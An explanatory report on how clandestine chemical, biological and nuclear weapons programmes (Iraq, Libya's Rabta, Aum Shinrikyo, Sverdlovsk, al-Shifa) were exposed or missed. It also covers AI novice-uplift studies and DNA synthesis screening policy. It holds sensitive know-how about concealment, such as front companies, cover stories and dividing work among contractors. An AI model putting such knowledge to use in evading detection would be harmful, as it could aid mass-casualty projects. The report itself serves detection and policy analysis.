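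UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (April 1995) records that an Iraqi state import office bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988. Iraq said it was for hospital laboratories, which use medium to diagnose infections. But by Iraq's own account, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. The purchase would have lasted them about 200 years, and the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. UNSCOM complained that Iraq's consumption figures were vague and kept changing, but even if the hospitals had used ten times as much, they would still have had nearly 20 years' supply.

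Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, but an error in the quantity would not explain the packaging. Opened medium spoils quickly, so hospitals normally buy it in packs of a kilogram or less, whereas this medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order also left out the kinds that hospitals use most. UNSCOM had information that Iraq bought more medium in 1989 and 1990. The health ministry also kept ordering small amounts through its own import office, including a few kilograms of two kinds that the state office had bought by the tonne months earlier.

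The inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq said that it had sent the other 17 tonnes, at least 85 years' supply, to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had sent replacements to the looted hospitals, although Iraq still had plenty in good condition. Iraq produced documents to support part of its story, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

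According to the Federation of American Scientists, UNSCOM tried in autumn 1994 to account for all the growth medium and equipment Iraq had acquired. This strengthened its suspicion of Al Hakam, a factory that Iraq said made animal feed. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had bought these supplies for biological weapons and had already used some of them.

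On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme and made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, though it denied putting them into weapons. Before this admission, UNSCOM had collected evidence that included suppliers' information about the medium and equipment, according to the *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) of UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM. In August Hussein Kamel, the general who had directed much of Iraq's weapons work, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. The following year, it destroyed Al Hakam and some 28 tonnes of medium and chemical ingredients under UNSCOM's supervision.

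Splitting the 1988 purchase into forty orders of about a tonne each would not have changed the national total of 39 tonnes, and each order would still have supplied all of Iraq's hospitals for roughly five years. Comparing imports with legitimate demand worked because Iraq had little legitimate demand for medium and because foreign suppliers had records that Iraq could not destroy. The same 39 tonnes might not have stood out in a country with a large drug industry. UNSCOM also had the right to search warehouses and question officials, which hardly any investigator has, yet seven years passed between the imports and the confession.

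The medium was more useful for exposing the programme than for measuring it. In October 1995, UNSCOM reported a strong suspicion that Iraq had adjusted its new figures for agent production and medium use to explain the missing tonnes. UNSCOM had published its own figures in April, so Iraq knew the total it had to account for. In December, UNSCOM (1995) reported that it still couldn't draw up a balance because Iraq had not given definite figures for the agents and weapons it had made and destroyed. More than three years later, UNSCOM (1999) reported no improvement and admitted that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it between 1991 and 1995.

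Spending was no easier to track without financial records. Documents that UNSCOM obtained only after Kamel's defection showed that Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment had made at least $100 million of undeclared purchases.

### The enrichment programme that intelligence agencies missed

Iraq's main enrichment method before the Gulf War, electromagnetic enrichment, should have been one of the easiest to notice because it wastes a great deal of energy as heat. The method separates uranium isotopes by sending charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply. The United States enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb with machines of this kind, called calutrons, but soon changed to more efficient methods. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995) suggests that a satellite might detect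 the heat, or that investigators might find a warmer river where a plant discharged its cooling water.

Iraq built similar machines and produced a small quantity of highly enriched uranium. The Office of Technology Assessment considered the production of nuclear material the best opportunity to detect a secret weapons programme, but Western intelligence agencies missed Iraq's effort to produce it.

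International inspectors missed it too, even though Iraq had put prototype equipment on the same sites as civilian nuclear facilities that the IAEA visited regularly. The inspectors could check the declared material, but they normally had no access to buildings that were not on their list, even those next door. The IAEA had assumed that national intelligence services would find any secret plants.

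Agencies may have paid little attention to a method that the Americans had abandoned in the 1940s. The programme's early stage probably mattered too, because a plant gives off its full heat only at full scale, and Iraq had made only a little enriched uranium when the war interrupted it. The overall signs of scale are weakest at the start of a project, when stopping it would be easiest. The civilian facilities also gave outside observers an innocent explanation for the guards, the power supply and the scientists.

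Gas centrifuges use far less energy than calutrons, so they give off less heat for inspectors to find. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that they place an unusual load on the electricity supply, which instruments can detect, and make a distinctive noise that someone might recognise under some conditions. It thought inspectors could find most large commercial enrichment plants through their emissions, but that a small, carefully built plant making enough uranium for one or two bombs a year could be quite difficult to detect.

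A centrifuge plant needs many machines, so the programme's size may be easier to see in its purchases than in its buildings. In Libya's case, however, the people best placed to add up the purchases were intelligence officers who had already penetrated A. Q. Khan's network.

### Dust, rivers and photographs

In the month or so between the end of the war and the first nuclear inspections, Iraq removed much of the most incriminating equipment, buried some of it in the desert, and invented explanations for what was left. Inspectors wiped dust from the remaining equipment and collected samples in and around the buildings. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, laboratory analysis of these samples played a key part in disproving Iraq's explanations.

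The method works because every industrial process lets some traces escape. By 1995 laboratories could identify less than a billionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is everywhere, so finding it means little. Uranium with an altered share of uranium-235 is a sure sign of nuclear activity, though that may have happened somewhere else.

Unlike accounting, environmental sampling doesn't depend on honest records. It is more like searching for a telltale material than measuring a total, since one speck of highly enriched uranium in a building where it shouldn't be is enough to raise suspicion. Sampling can also help show that a declared total is wrong. In North Korea, samples and other evidence led the IAEA to conclude that the country's declared plutonium did not match the amount of processing it had done.

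The IAEA believed that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have revealed Iraq's programme. The Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious, because Iraq might have moved the secret work away from the inspected sites if it had expected sampling. But separate sites would have cost much more, and other kinds of surveillance might have detected them.

Sampling is much less effective when nobody knows where to look. In IAEA trials, samples sometimes revealed nuclear activity from several kilometres away, but a country is much larger than that. Rivers help because they collect traces from a wide area, and investigators can follow a positive result upstream. In Iraq, IAEA experts used UNSCOM's helicopters to sample water from near the Turkish border to the area around Basra. Air is harder to monitor because the wind carries a plume unpredictably. The Office of Technology Assessment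 expected that monitoring a whole country's air would take a great many stations and be very expensive.

Aerial photographs cover large areas more easily, but they show buildings and not what happens inside them. By December 1995, UNSCOM had flown 277 missions over Iraq with a high-altitude U-2 aircraft and more than 600 with its Baghdad-based aerial team. Al Hakam was never hidden from these flights, and inspectors first visited it in 1991, after Iraq had removed the obvious signs of its earlier work. According to UNMOVIC, it continued to operate, and even expanded, as a civilian factory.

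Commercial satellites later made such pictures available to organisations without spy planes. After its inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, UNMOVIC bought new images of Baghdad, Mosul and other areas and compared them with pre-war ones. Today's images are sharper and more frequent, but they still show only the outside of a site. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, IAEA inspectors lost access to them. Anyone could buy pictures of the craters within days of the bombing, but the pictures could not show how much enriched uranium Iran still had or where it was.

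## Why do chemical weapons plants pass as civilian, and what has exposed them?

From the air, a chemical weapons plant looks like any other chemical works, with tanks, pipes and a fence. A visitor on the ground might not be able to tell the difference either. In the late 1980s, the United States was trying to persuade other governments that Libya had built a poison gas factory. But William Burns, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, admitted that "a chemical manufacturing plant is a chemical manufacturing plant", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Gas Plant a Murky Task*.

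Making drugs, pesticides or chemical weapons involves heating, cooling, mixing and separating liquids. The overlap with pesticides is especially close because nerve agents came out of the same research. German chemists identified the nerve agent sarin in 1938 while re-examining toxic insecticides (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, *Aum Shinrikyo*, 2012). Ordinary chemical companies also handle poisonous and corrosive substances every day, so a contractor would expect to see protective suits and strong ventilation.

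The finished agent is much more revealing than the equipment, because it has almost no civilian uses. But it exists during only part of the project, usually inside a building that the owner controls.

### Libya's pharmaceutical plant at Rabta

The factory that worried Burns was at Rabta, about 40 kilometres south of Tripoli. Libya called it Pharma 150 and insisted it was for making medicines. Private companies from a dozen countries, in both the Western and Eastern blocs, helped build it, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*. The most important was the West German firm Imhausen-Chemie.

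Other German suppliers later claimed they thought their goods were for a pharmaceutical plant in Hong Kong, where Imhausen had a trading company. Both the product and the destination in this cover story were false. A supplier who checked only whether the equipment suited a drug factory would have found that it did, but would have been more worried to learn that it was going to Libya.

The firms' claims of ignorance are self-serving, and at least one other company may have known more. A witness told investigators that a subsidiary of Salzgitter, a state-controlled steel group, sold the blueprints knowing that the plant would be in Libya and would make highly toxic substances, according to a report in the German magazine *Stern* relayed by Robert McCartney of the Washington Post. The witness was a manager at Imhausen, which had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. Wisconsin Project's *Libya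 Chemical Milestones* records that in 1990 a German court sentenced Imhausen's head to five years for tax evasion and for helping to build the plant.

So Rabta, like the Khan network, probably had a main contractor who understood the project, suppliers who didn't, and others whose knowledge is disputed. Somebody has to design a chemical plant as a whole, and that person is hard to deceive about what it will make.

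American satellites revealed a large construction site at Rabta in the early 1980s, according to Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons*. The pictures could not show what the plant would produce, so the public argument was largely about how badly the site fitted Libya's claim that it was a pharmaceutical plant. Burns said that if Libya was telling the truth, Rabta would be "the most heavily defended pharmaceutical plant in the world". Kyle Olson, an analyst for the American chemical industry, told the Los Angeles Times that most countries don't expect anyone to attack their aspirin. He also doubted that building a drug factory in such a remote place made economic sense when the world market already had too many.

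Neither mismatch was conclusive. The United States had bombed Libya in 1986, which gave its government a reason to defend anything valuable, and governments often build factories that lose money. Together the mismatches were better evidence, especially alongside the investigation of the suppliers. Libya eventually declared a chemical arsenal, so the Americans were right to be suspicious. But the public accusations came several years after the first satellite evidence, and the plant remained after it was exposed. In 1995 the CIA considered it inactive but still capable of making chemical weapons.

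### Aum Shinrikyo's factory

Aum Shinrikyo built its plant without government protection. Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, founded the group in the 1980s, and the Tokyo authorities recognised it as a religion in 1989. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) puts its membership at about 50,000, mostly in Russia, and its assets at more than $1 billion. Danzig and colleagues wrote the most detailed study of its weapons programmes for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. They interviewed former leaders, some on death row, and warn that these witnesses had incomplete memories and their own points of view.

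In 1990 Aum bought land in the village of Namino through a front company and began building what was meant to be its first chemical plant. The neighbours were furious when they learned who owned it. That October police, who knew nothing about any weapons, arrested three of the group's leaders over the land purchase. Aum feared a wider search and dismantled the site.

Aum tried again in 1993, at its compound near Mount Fuji, where a young chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, made a few grams of sarin in a laboratory. Tsuchiya told Danzig and colleagues that his superior, Hideo Murai, had described the work as a way to recognise the poison if enemies used it against the group. He therefore saw no need for secrecy and ordered his equipment through a company openly linked to Aum. If his account is true, even the chemist making the sarin was at first given a cover story.

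Murai then asked for about 70 tons. Aum set up two more front companies to buy equipment and chemicals, and about 100 members worked on a factory called Satyan 7. The United Nations later estimated that the building and its contents had cost $30 million. Police found that the group had acquired more than 100 tons of chemical ingredients. A chemical company could buy that much without seeming unusual, so the front companies made it harder for suppliers to notice that the buyer was a religious group.

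The factory never produced usable sarin. Japan's Ministry of Justice describes it as nearly complete, but Danzig and colleagues concluded that only the early stages of the process worked. All the sarin Aum used came from laboratories. The batches its members remembered add up to some tens of kilograms, less than a thousandth of the planned amount. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, thought the group would have managed mass production within a few years.

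Danzig and colleagues attribute much of this failure to secrecy. Aum gave the important work to a few trusted leaders who had little experience running industrial projects, and it often made its own equipment when it could have bought better. Outside engineers might have built a working plant, but they could also have recognised what it was for.

Aum had frequent accidents. In December 1993 a truck it had built to spread sarin caught fire during an attempted assassination, and the gas nearly killed one of the attackers. Hurried welding left Satyan 7 with leaking pipes. In July 1994 a vessel overflowed and spilled toxic liquid inside and outside the building, and neighbours complained of a strange smell. Another leak followed in November.

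By then Aum had killed people with sarin. On 27 June 1994 its members released the gas from a truck in Matsumoto, beside a building where three judges lived. The judges were about to rule on a lawsuit against the group. According to a US Senate staff report published by FAS, all three fell ill and the court postponed its decision, as Aum had hoped. The attack killed eight people. Counts of the injured range from 140, the number who later received official benefits, to more than 600.

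On 20 March 1995 five Aum members punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo subway trains. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's security intelligence agency (PSIA), gives 13 deaths and more than 5,800 injuries, and more recent accounts give 14 deaths. Danzig and colleagues think that only a few hundred people suffered serious physical injuries, because the larger figures include almost everyone who sought compensation. The attack fell well short of killing thousands, although Aum had more money than most terrorists. It might have killed many more if the group had not destroyed its purer sarin that winter for fear of a raid.

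### Why the police waited

In Matsumoto, the police first suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a machinery salesman and one of the victims, who lived next to the place where Aum had parked. He called for help at 11:09 p.m. after his wife lost consciousness. The next call from a victim came 29 minutes later, according to The Japan Times (2014). Police also found weedkiller in his house. But the person living closest to a gas release is likely to report it first, guilty or not, and many innocent households own weedkiller. These clues implicated Kono only if the police had already decided that the culprit was a local amateur.

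Police soon had better clues. Takashi Kakimi, who headed the criminal affairs bureau of Japan's National Police Agency, published a book about the case in 2025. A review of it, *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, says that by early August 1994 police had noticed a judge in Aum's lawsuit among the casualties and had learned that a company linked to Aum had bought chemicals that could be used to make sarin. At about the same time, another police force found a reference to sarin in an Aum newsletter printed before the attack. In late September the national agency heard that fumes had killed plants near the group's compound.

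Police took soil from the area, and on 16 November their laboratory reported finding a breakdown product of sarin. Four months before the subway attack, investigators had therefore connected a motive, suspicious purchases, a leak and chemical evidence that all pointed to the same group.

The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) reports that Kakimi's bureau drew up a plan to search Aum's buildings nine days after the laboratory's report. Senior officials met on 15 December and decided after an hour that a search would be premature. In late February the bureau settled on early March for the search. Aum then abducted a man in Tokyo, which brought in the capital's police, and the agencies moved towards a raid on 22 March. They were still arguing about the arrangements on 19 March, the day before the attack.

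Some of the obstacles to a raid were real. Japan had no law against making poison gas, so police needed another crime to justify a search, and they lacked the evidence to arrest suspects in the two kidnapping cases they had chosen. Officers also needed protective clothing from the military to enter a sarin plant safely. The local forces with jurisdiction were too small for the raid. The Tokyo police had enough staff but no case of their own until the abduction. Aum's religious status probably also made officials more cautious.

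Kakimi nevertheless accepts some of the blame. He told The Asahi Shimbun that the police could have searched the site before finishing their other investigations, because they suspected it held sarin. This criticism seems fair, although officials in December did not know they had only three months. They had been wrong about Kono, and a failed raid on a religious group would have been embarrassing. But they should have given more weight to the fourth or fifth clue.

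The delay also gave Aum time to react. On 1 January 1995, the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper reported the sarin residue on its front page, according to FCCJ, the foreign correspondents' club in Tokyo. Aum's leaders spent the next two months destroying stocks and equipment. When they learned that a raid was coming, they made a hurried, impure batch and attacked first. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure never persuaded Aum to give up chemical weapons, but that it badly disrupted the work and probably made the final attack less deadly. The pressure also determined when the attack happened, which is a good reason not to alert suspects to a search weeks in advance.

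### The strike on al-Shifa

The United States acted much faster in Sudan, on weaker evidence. On 20 August 1998, less than two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, US cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. The Independent quotes an American official who was highly confident that the factory made an ingredient unique to the nerve agent VX. The official also said that the United States had seen no commercial products from al-Shifa and that Sudanese soldiers patrolled its perimeter.

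Journalists reached the site within hours, and evidence against parts of this case began to emerge. The factory did not belong to Sudan's military industry, contrary to what the official had believed. Kroll Associates, a security firm whose findings supported the factory owner's case, found no secret activity and no more security than at any other chemical plant. WSWS (1999), a socialist website hostile to the strike, reported these findings. Kroll's client had an interest in the result, but other visitors can easily check how heavily a site is guarded.

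The only hard evidence was a soil sample that an agent had collected near the factory and that reportedly contained the suspicious ingredient. American officials said the ingredient had no legitimate commercial use, but the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons treaty contradicted them, according to WSWS (1998), citing the New York Times. If the ingredient had other uses, finding it was much weaker evidence than finding VX itself. The sample also came from outside the factory, so it didn't show how the ingredient got there.

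Other scientists could not check the result. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, notes that officials released little beyond the claim and the rough dates of collection and analysis. Human Rights Watch (1998) called for an inspection of the ruins and asked the US government to disclose its evidence, warning that doubts would otherwise persist.

The American case still has some support. The New York Review of Books describes later court testimony by Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, as striking but partial corroboration that the group was involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum. But the work could have been done elsewhere in the city, so the testimony does not show that al-Shifa was the site. On the public evidence, al-Shifa was probably the ordinary pharmaceutical factory it appeared to be.

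Even careful investigators can also struggle to interpret traces in soil, as a case involving Aum shows. Australian police concluded that the group had tested nerve agent on sheep at a remote farm in 1993. They had found 29 dead sheep and, in the soil nearby, a small amount of a chemical that sarin leaves behind. Peter Haaland, a chemist who reviewed the evidence for Danzig and colleagues, pointed out that nobody had reported testing whether an ordinary rotting sheep could produce the same result. Nakagawa dismissed the story as an internet rumour, and Danzig and colleagues left the question open.

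A search needs less evidence than an air strike, so Japan was too cautious and the United States was too hasty. Japanese police had a stronger chemical finding near Satyan 7 than the one disputed sample the United States had, and they also had the purchases, the fumes and the deaths in Matsumoto as evidence. They could have searched the building, and if they had been wrong, the main consequence would have been an apology to Aum. The United States used missiles, which destroyed a factory and made any later inspection less useful.

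### Which signs recur

The same few signs appear in these cases, but most of them also have ordinary explanations.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Ordinary explanation | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smells, leaks and dead plants | Aum | Many chemical works leak | No known business there that would cause them |
| Poisoned people | Aum | Accidents with pesticides | Tests that identify a nerve agent |
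| Unusual guards or location | Rabta; alleged at al-Shifa | Theft, war or trade secrets | Security far beyond that of similar plants |
| Purchases that don't suit the buyer | Aum | A new business | A link between the front company and its owner |
| The agent or its traces | Aum; a disputed ingredient at al-Shifa | Contamination or another source | Repeat samples, controls and a second laboratory |

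People who aren't looking for weapons can still notice smells and injuries. The neighbours near Mount Fuji noticed the fumes, though they couldn't have known what caused them. The other signs depend on someone making a comparison, such as a customs officer who asks why a religion's companies need so many chemicals, or a laboratory that knows what to test for. Even a strong smell is useful only if somebody passes the complaint to an investigator who has heard about the purchases.

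Leaks also expose plants less reliably than Aum's case suggests. Its builders were inexperienced, hurried and trying to make tons of poison. A better-run plant would leak less, and so would a laboratory making a few kilograms. Aum made all its usable sarin in laboratories, while much of the evidence that alarmed its neighbours came from a factory that never worked.

Accidents would reveal more if the workers did not know what they were making. Aum's members had religious and criminal reasons to keep quiet when the gas made them ill. A hired technician who thought he was making pesticide would probably go to hospital, describe his job and ask his employer what had poisoned him.

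## Where can a biological weapons project be noticed or stopped?

Most of the equipment and training behind a biological weapon is civilian, so investigators rely more on informants, sites that don't suit their stated purpose, suspicious orders and outbreaks of disease than on recognising machinery. Iraq and the Soviet Union both hid biological weapons programmes for years behind innocent explanations. UN inspectors saw through Iraq's explanation mainly by studying a factory and its purchases. An accident raised suspicions about the Soviet programme, and a defector later described its scale.

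### Iraq's animal-feed factory

When UN inspectors first visited Al Hakam in 1991, the Iraqis told them that everything there had a "strictly peacetime application". According to the Middle East Policy Council, they said the factory made a protein supplement for chicken feed and a biological insecticide for crops. They showed professionally made products as proof, and the inspectors had no obvious reason to disbelieve them.

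This was a better cover story than petrochemical pipe because the factory could do what Iraq said it did. But the samples were weak evidence, because a weapons factory that had prepared for an inspection would have good feed to show a visitor, just as a real feed company would.

Richard Spertzel, who led the UN commission's biological team, learned more from the equipment. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze*, he says that the fermentation tanks were wrong for a feed business and made more sense for weapons. The plant also had design features a feed factory would not need.

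Mismatches like these can mislead. Iraq was under sanctions and often had to use whatever equipment it could find, and similar reasoning later led the CIA to the wrong conclusion about the aluminium tubes. The inspectors' case was stronger because they had separate evidence that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium it could not account for. The UN also required monthly records from Al Hakam, including its raw material orders and water consumption. Inspectors can use such figures to check whether a factory uses what its stated product needs, provided the factory reports them honestly.

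The Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the 2003 war, notes that by autumn 1994 the UN commission suspected other sites as well as Al Hakam. Inspections and interviews also led the commission to a "firm assessment" that Iraq's declarations about biology were "fundamentally wrong". Iraq admitted the programme in July 1995.

The foreign companies that sold Iraq the growth medium were useful witnesses partly because they had sold it as an ordinary product. Unlike a supplier who knows that a sale is criminal, an unwitting one has no reason to destroy the invoice, so it stays on file and an investigator can ask for it years later.

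### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, fell ill with anthrax, a bacterial disease usually caught from infected animals. At least 68 died, according to the National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes declassified documents. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US agencies believed the victims had breathed in spores that escaped from a military laboratory in the city.

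Contaminated meat and a leak from the military site could each explain the sick people and dead livestock, but meat would have caused cases wherever it was sold, while a leak would have caused them downwind. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), a study in *Science*, found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the city's southern edge. Animals had died farther south along the same line, which was parallel to the wind shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would have been very unlikely to produce that pattern.

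That study appeared fifteen years after the leak. The Soviet government presented its account to a conference on the biological weapons treaty in 1986 and to the US National Academy of Sciences in 1988. Carmen Chas Bartolome quotes a later verdict that these explanations were "a consciously contrived fraud". Boris Yeltsin, who had been the city's Communist Party chief in 1979, acknowledged the leak in 1992 as president of Russia, according to the newspaper Dawn.

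The outbreak pointed to one laboratory but could not show how much work was going on elsewhere. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the programme who defected, supplied much of that information. UTMB's *Death on a Breeze* notes that his book revealed secret development on a large scale. Alibek also repeated an explanation of the accident he had heard from others, that one shift had removed a clogged air filter and the next had missed the note asking for a replacement.

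The military did not tell the civilian authorities what had happened. Dawn reports that hospital officials were told only to prepare for an unspecified infectious disease. A government can keep doctors ignorant, at least for a while. A private orchestrator does not have that power, but an outbreak is still a bad way to discover a weapons project because by then people are already dying.

### Does dividing the work destroy the skill it needs?

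An orchestrator who wants to avoid defectors like Alibek has a reason to divide the work so that nobody understands it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, makes an argument that implies this would badly damage the project. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) describes weapons development as slow, expensive and rarely as successful as its sponsors expect, however much they spend.

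Her explanation is tacit knowledge. A written procedure contains only what its author could put into words, and it is written for the conditions in which the author worked. A baker who moves to a town with different flour, water and ovens may have to relearn how to make a familiar loaf. Someone who has only the baker's recipe is worse off, because he doesn't know which parts to change.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives a Soviet example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took another three years of experiments. The factory took five years in all to achieve production, and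 the result differed from the original.

She distinguishes individual skill from what she calls communal knowledge, which a team builds up by working together and which no single member fully possesses. When the team separates, its members keep their own skills, but the communal knowledge tends to disappear. Contractors who never meet would not build it up at all. In a 2012 article also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, she argues that secrecy makes the problem worse because it restricts how knowledge spreads. She finds the same effect in South Africa's programme and in Aum Shinrikyo.

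She also argues that a project passes through several stages that need different skills, and that a failure at one can ruin the work done before it. A contractor who doesn't know what the next stage requires can't tell whether his own work is good enough. The Khan network had a similar difficulty with Tradefin's pipework. Steel pipes can be stored while someone finds the mistake, but biological material is much more sensitive to handling and to its surroundings.

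The historical evidence is limited because most of it comes from governments that wanted dependable weapons in military quantities, which is more than a single attack would need. The Soviet factory also eventually succeeded, so its example shows that the need for tacit knowledge can delay a well-funded project by years but will not always stop one.

The main reply is that better tools have reduced the skill required, and that an AI can now act as the experienced colleague a beginner lacks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. Novices were given biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had also taken four of the tests using only the internet, and novices with AI did better than the experts on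 three of them. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a beginner may not notice when an AI's instructions are wrong, and that even correct instructions do not provide practical skill and still have to be adapted to a particular laboratory. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, but says they would still have to test its suggestions by experiment. Problems solved on a computer cannot settle this disagreement because they leave out the hands-on work, which she considers hardest.

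### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of the time with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus.

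Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The AI group did tend to get further. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

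The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the central tasks.

The result seems at first to support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. The participants had plenty of instructions and a fully equipped laboratory, but nearly all of them failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits her view that people learn some skills better by watching than by reading.

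However, more than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. So some tacit knowledge is easier to acquire alone than specialists suppose. On another task, the models often gave wrong technical information. This was a failure of explicit knowledge, which a better model could correct without making anyone more skilful. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones are much more capable.

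The experiment also left out much of what an orchestrator would have to arrange. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask participants to join the steps into one project. Nobody had to hand unfinished work to a stranger, so the trial did not test how much a project suffers when separate contractors do the parts. The trial shows that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but it is poor evidence about trained people using the models of late 2026.

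The leaders of several AI companies consider the risk serious enough to justify legislation. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for laws that require companies to screen synthetic DNA orders. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists Nobel laureates, security experts and the heads of American DNA manufacturers among the other signatories. The letter is weaker evidence of how large the AI executives think the risk is, because DNA manufacturers would bear most of the cost of such a law.

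### DNA orders and customer checks

Researchers routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it. In screening, software compares an order with genetic sequences linked to dangerous organisms or toxins, while staff check that the customer is genuine. People handling an order may not recognize a dangerous sequence, so screening ensures that software able to recognize one checks the order before it ships.

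A match does not prove bad intent, because vaccine researchers and public health laboratories have good reasons to study dangerous organisms. The customer check therefore compares the order with the buyer's stated work, much as Spertzel compared Al Hakam's tanks with the feed business.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy that replaces a weaker framework from 2024. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. It takes full effect in October 2027, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and stay ineligible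 for up to five years.

The earlier framework relied mostly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology will set standards and test the screening systems, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Flagged orders will go directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

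The policy is a condition of federal funding, not a general law. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by DNA suppliers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bill. Neither had become law by mid-November, when NTI urged Congress to combine them and pass the result early in its next term.

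Britain has published voluntary guidance for suppliers and users. In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were considering a law on screening and customer checks. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, rules tied to research funding and a universal legal requirement. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

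Screening is still incomplete and imperfect. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out goals for improving it by 2030.

### Inspections and disease surveillance

Governments can also control what happens inside laboratories. In July 2026 the White House restricted "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means experiments that make a disease-causing organism more harmful. The rules depend on an experiment's possible consequences, whereas earlier ones relied on a limited list of organisms (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Such rules mainly affect legitimate institutions, but they may still help expose a secret project, because a laboratory worker who knows that an experiment needs approval has a reason to ask whether anyone obtained it.

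Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is wary of regulating each new technology because of worst-case fears. She would put more effort into export controls and into adding inspections to the biological weapons treaty. Export controls force a secret programme to buy whatever it can find, and the pieces may not work well together. Inspections can set a programme back even when they find nothing, because people who expect one may stop work, move equipment or destroy material. Aum did all three in its chemical weapons programme in early 1995, and she argues that such interruptions harm biological work more than chemical work.

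If all these checks fail, doctors and laboratories may still notice an outbreak early. By October 2024, Britain had a prototype "biothreats radar" and was running pilots for a national surveillance network, according to a government statement published by Parallel Parliament (2024). *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test of existing monitoring systems and examines where they failed.

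Surveillance works even when no one knows who caused an outbreak, or whether anyone did. It helps most against contagious diseases, because stopping an early case also prevents the later cases it would have caused. For a disease that doesn't spread between people, an early warning cannot prevent the first exposures, but doctors can learn from it what they are treating. Doctors in Sverdlovsk had to work that out for themselves.

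## How much harm can drones built from consumer parts do?

A beginner can buy a small drone and fly it the same afternoon. It has a light frame, a few electric motors, a battery, a radio and a camera, the same parts that farmers, surveyors and wedding photographers use. Even a seller who studied an order closely would learn almost nothing about the buyer's intentions, because attackers also want a drone that flies steadily and sends back a clear picture.

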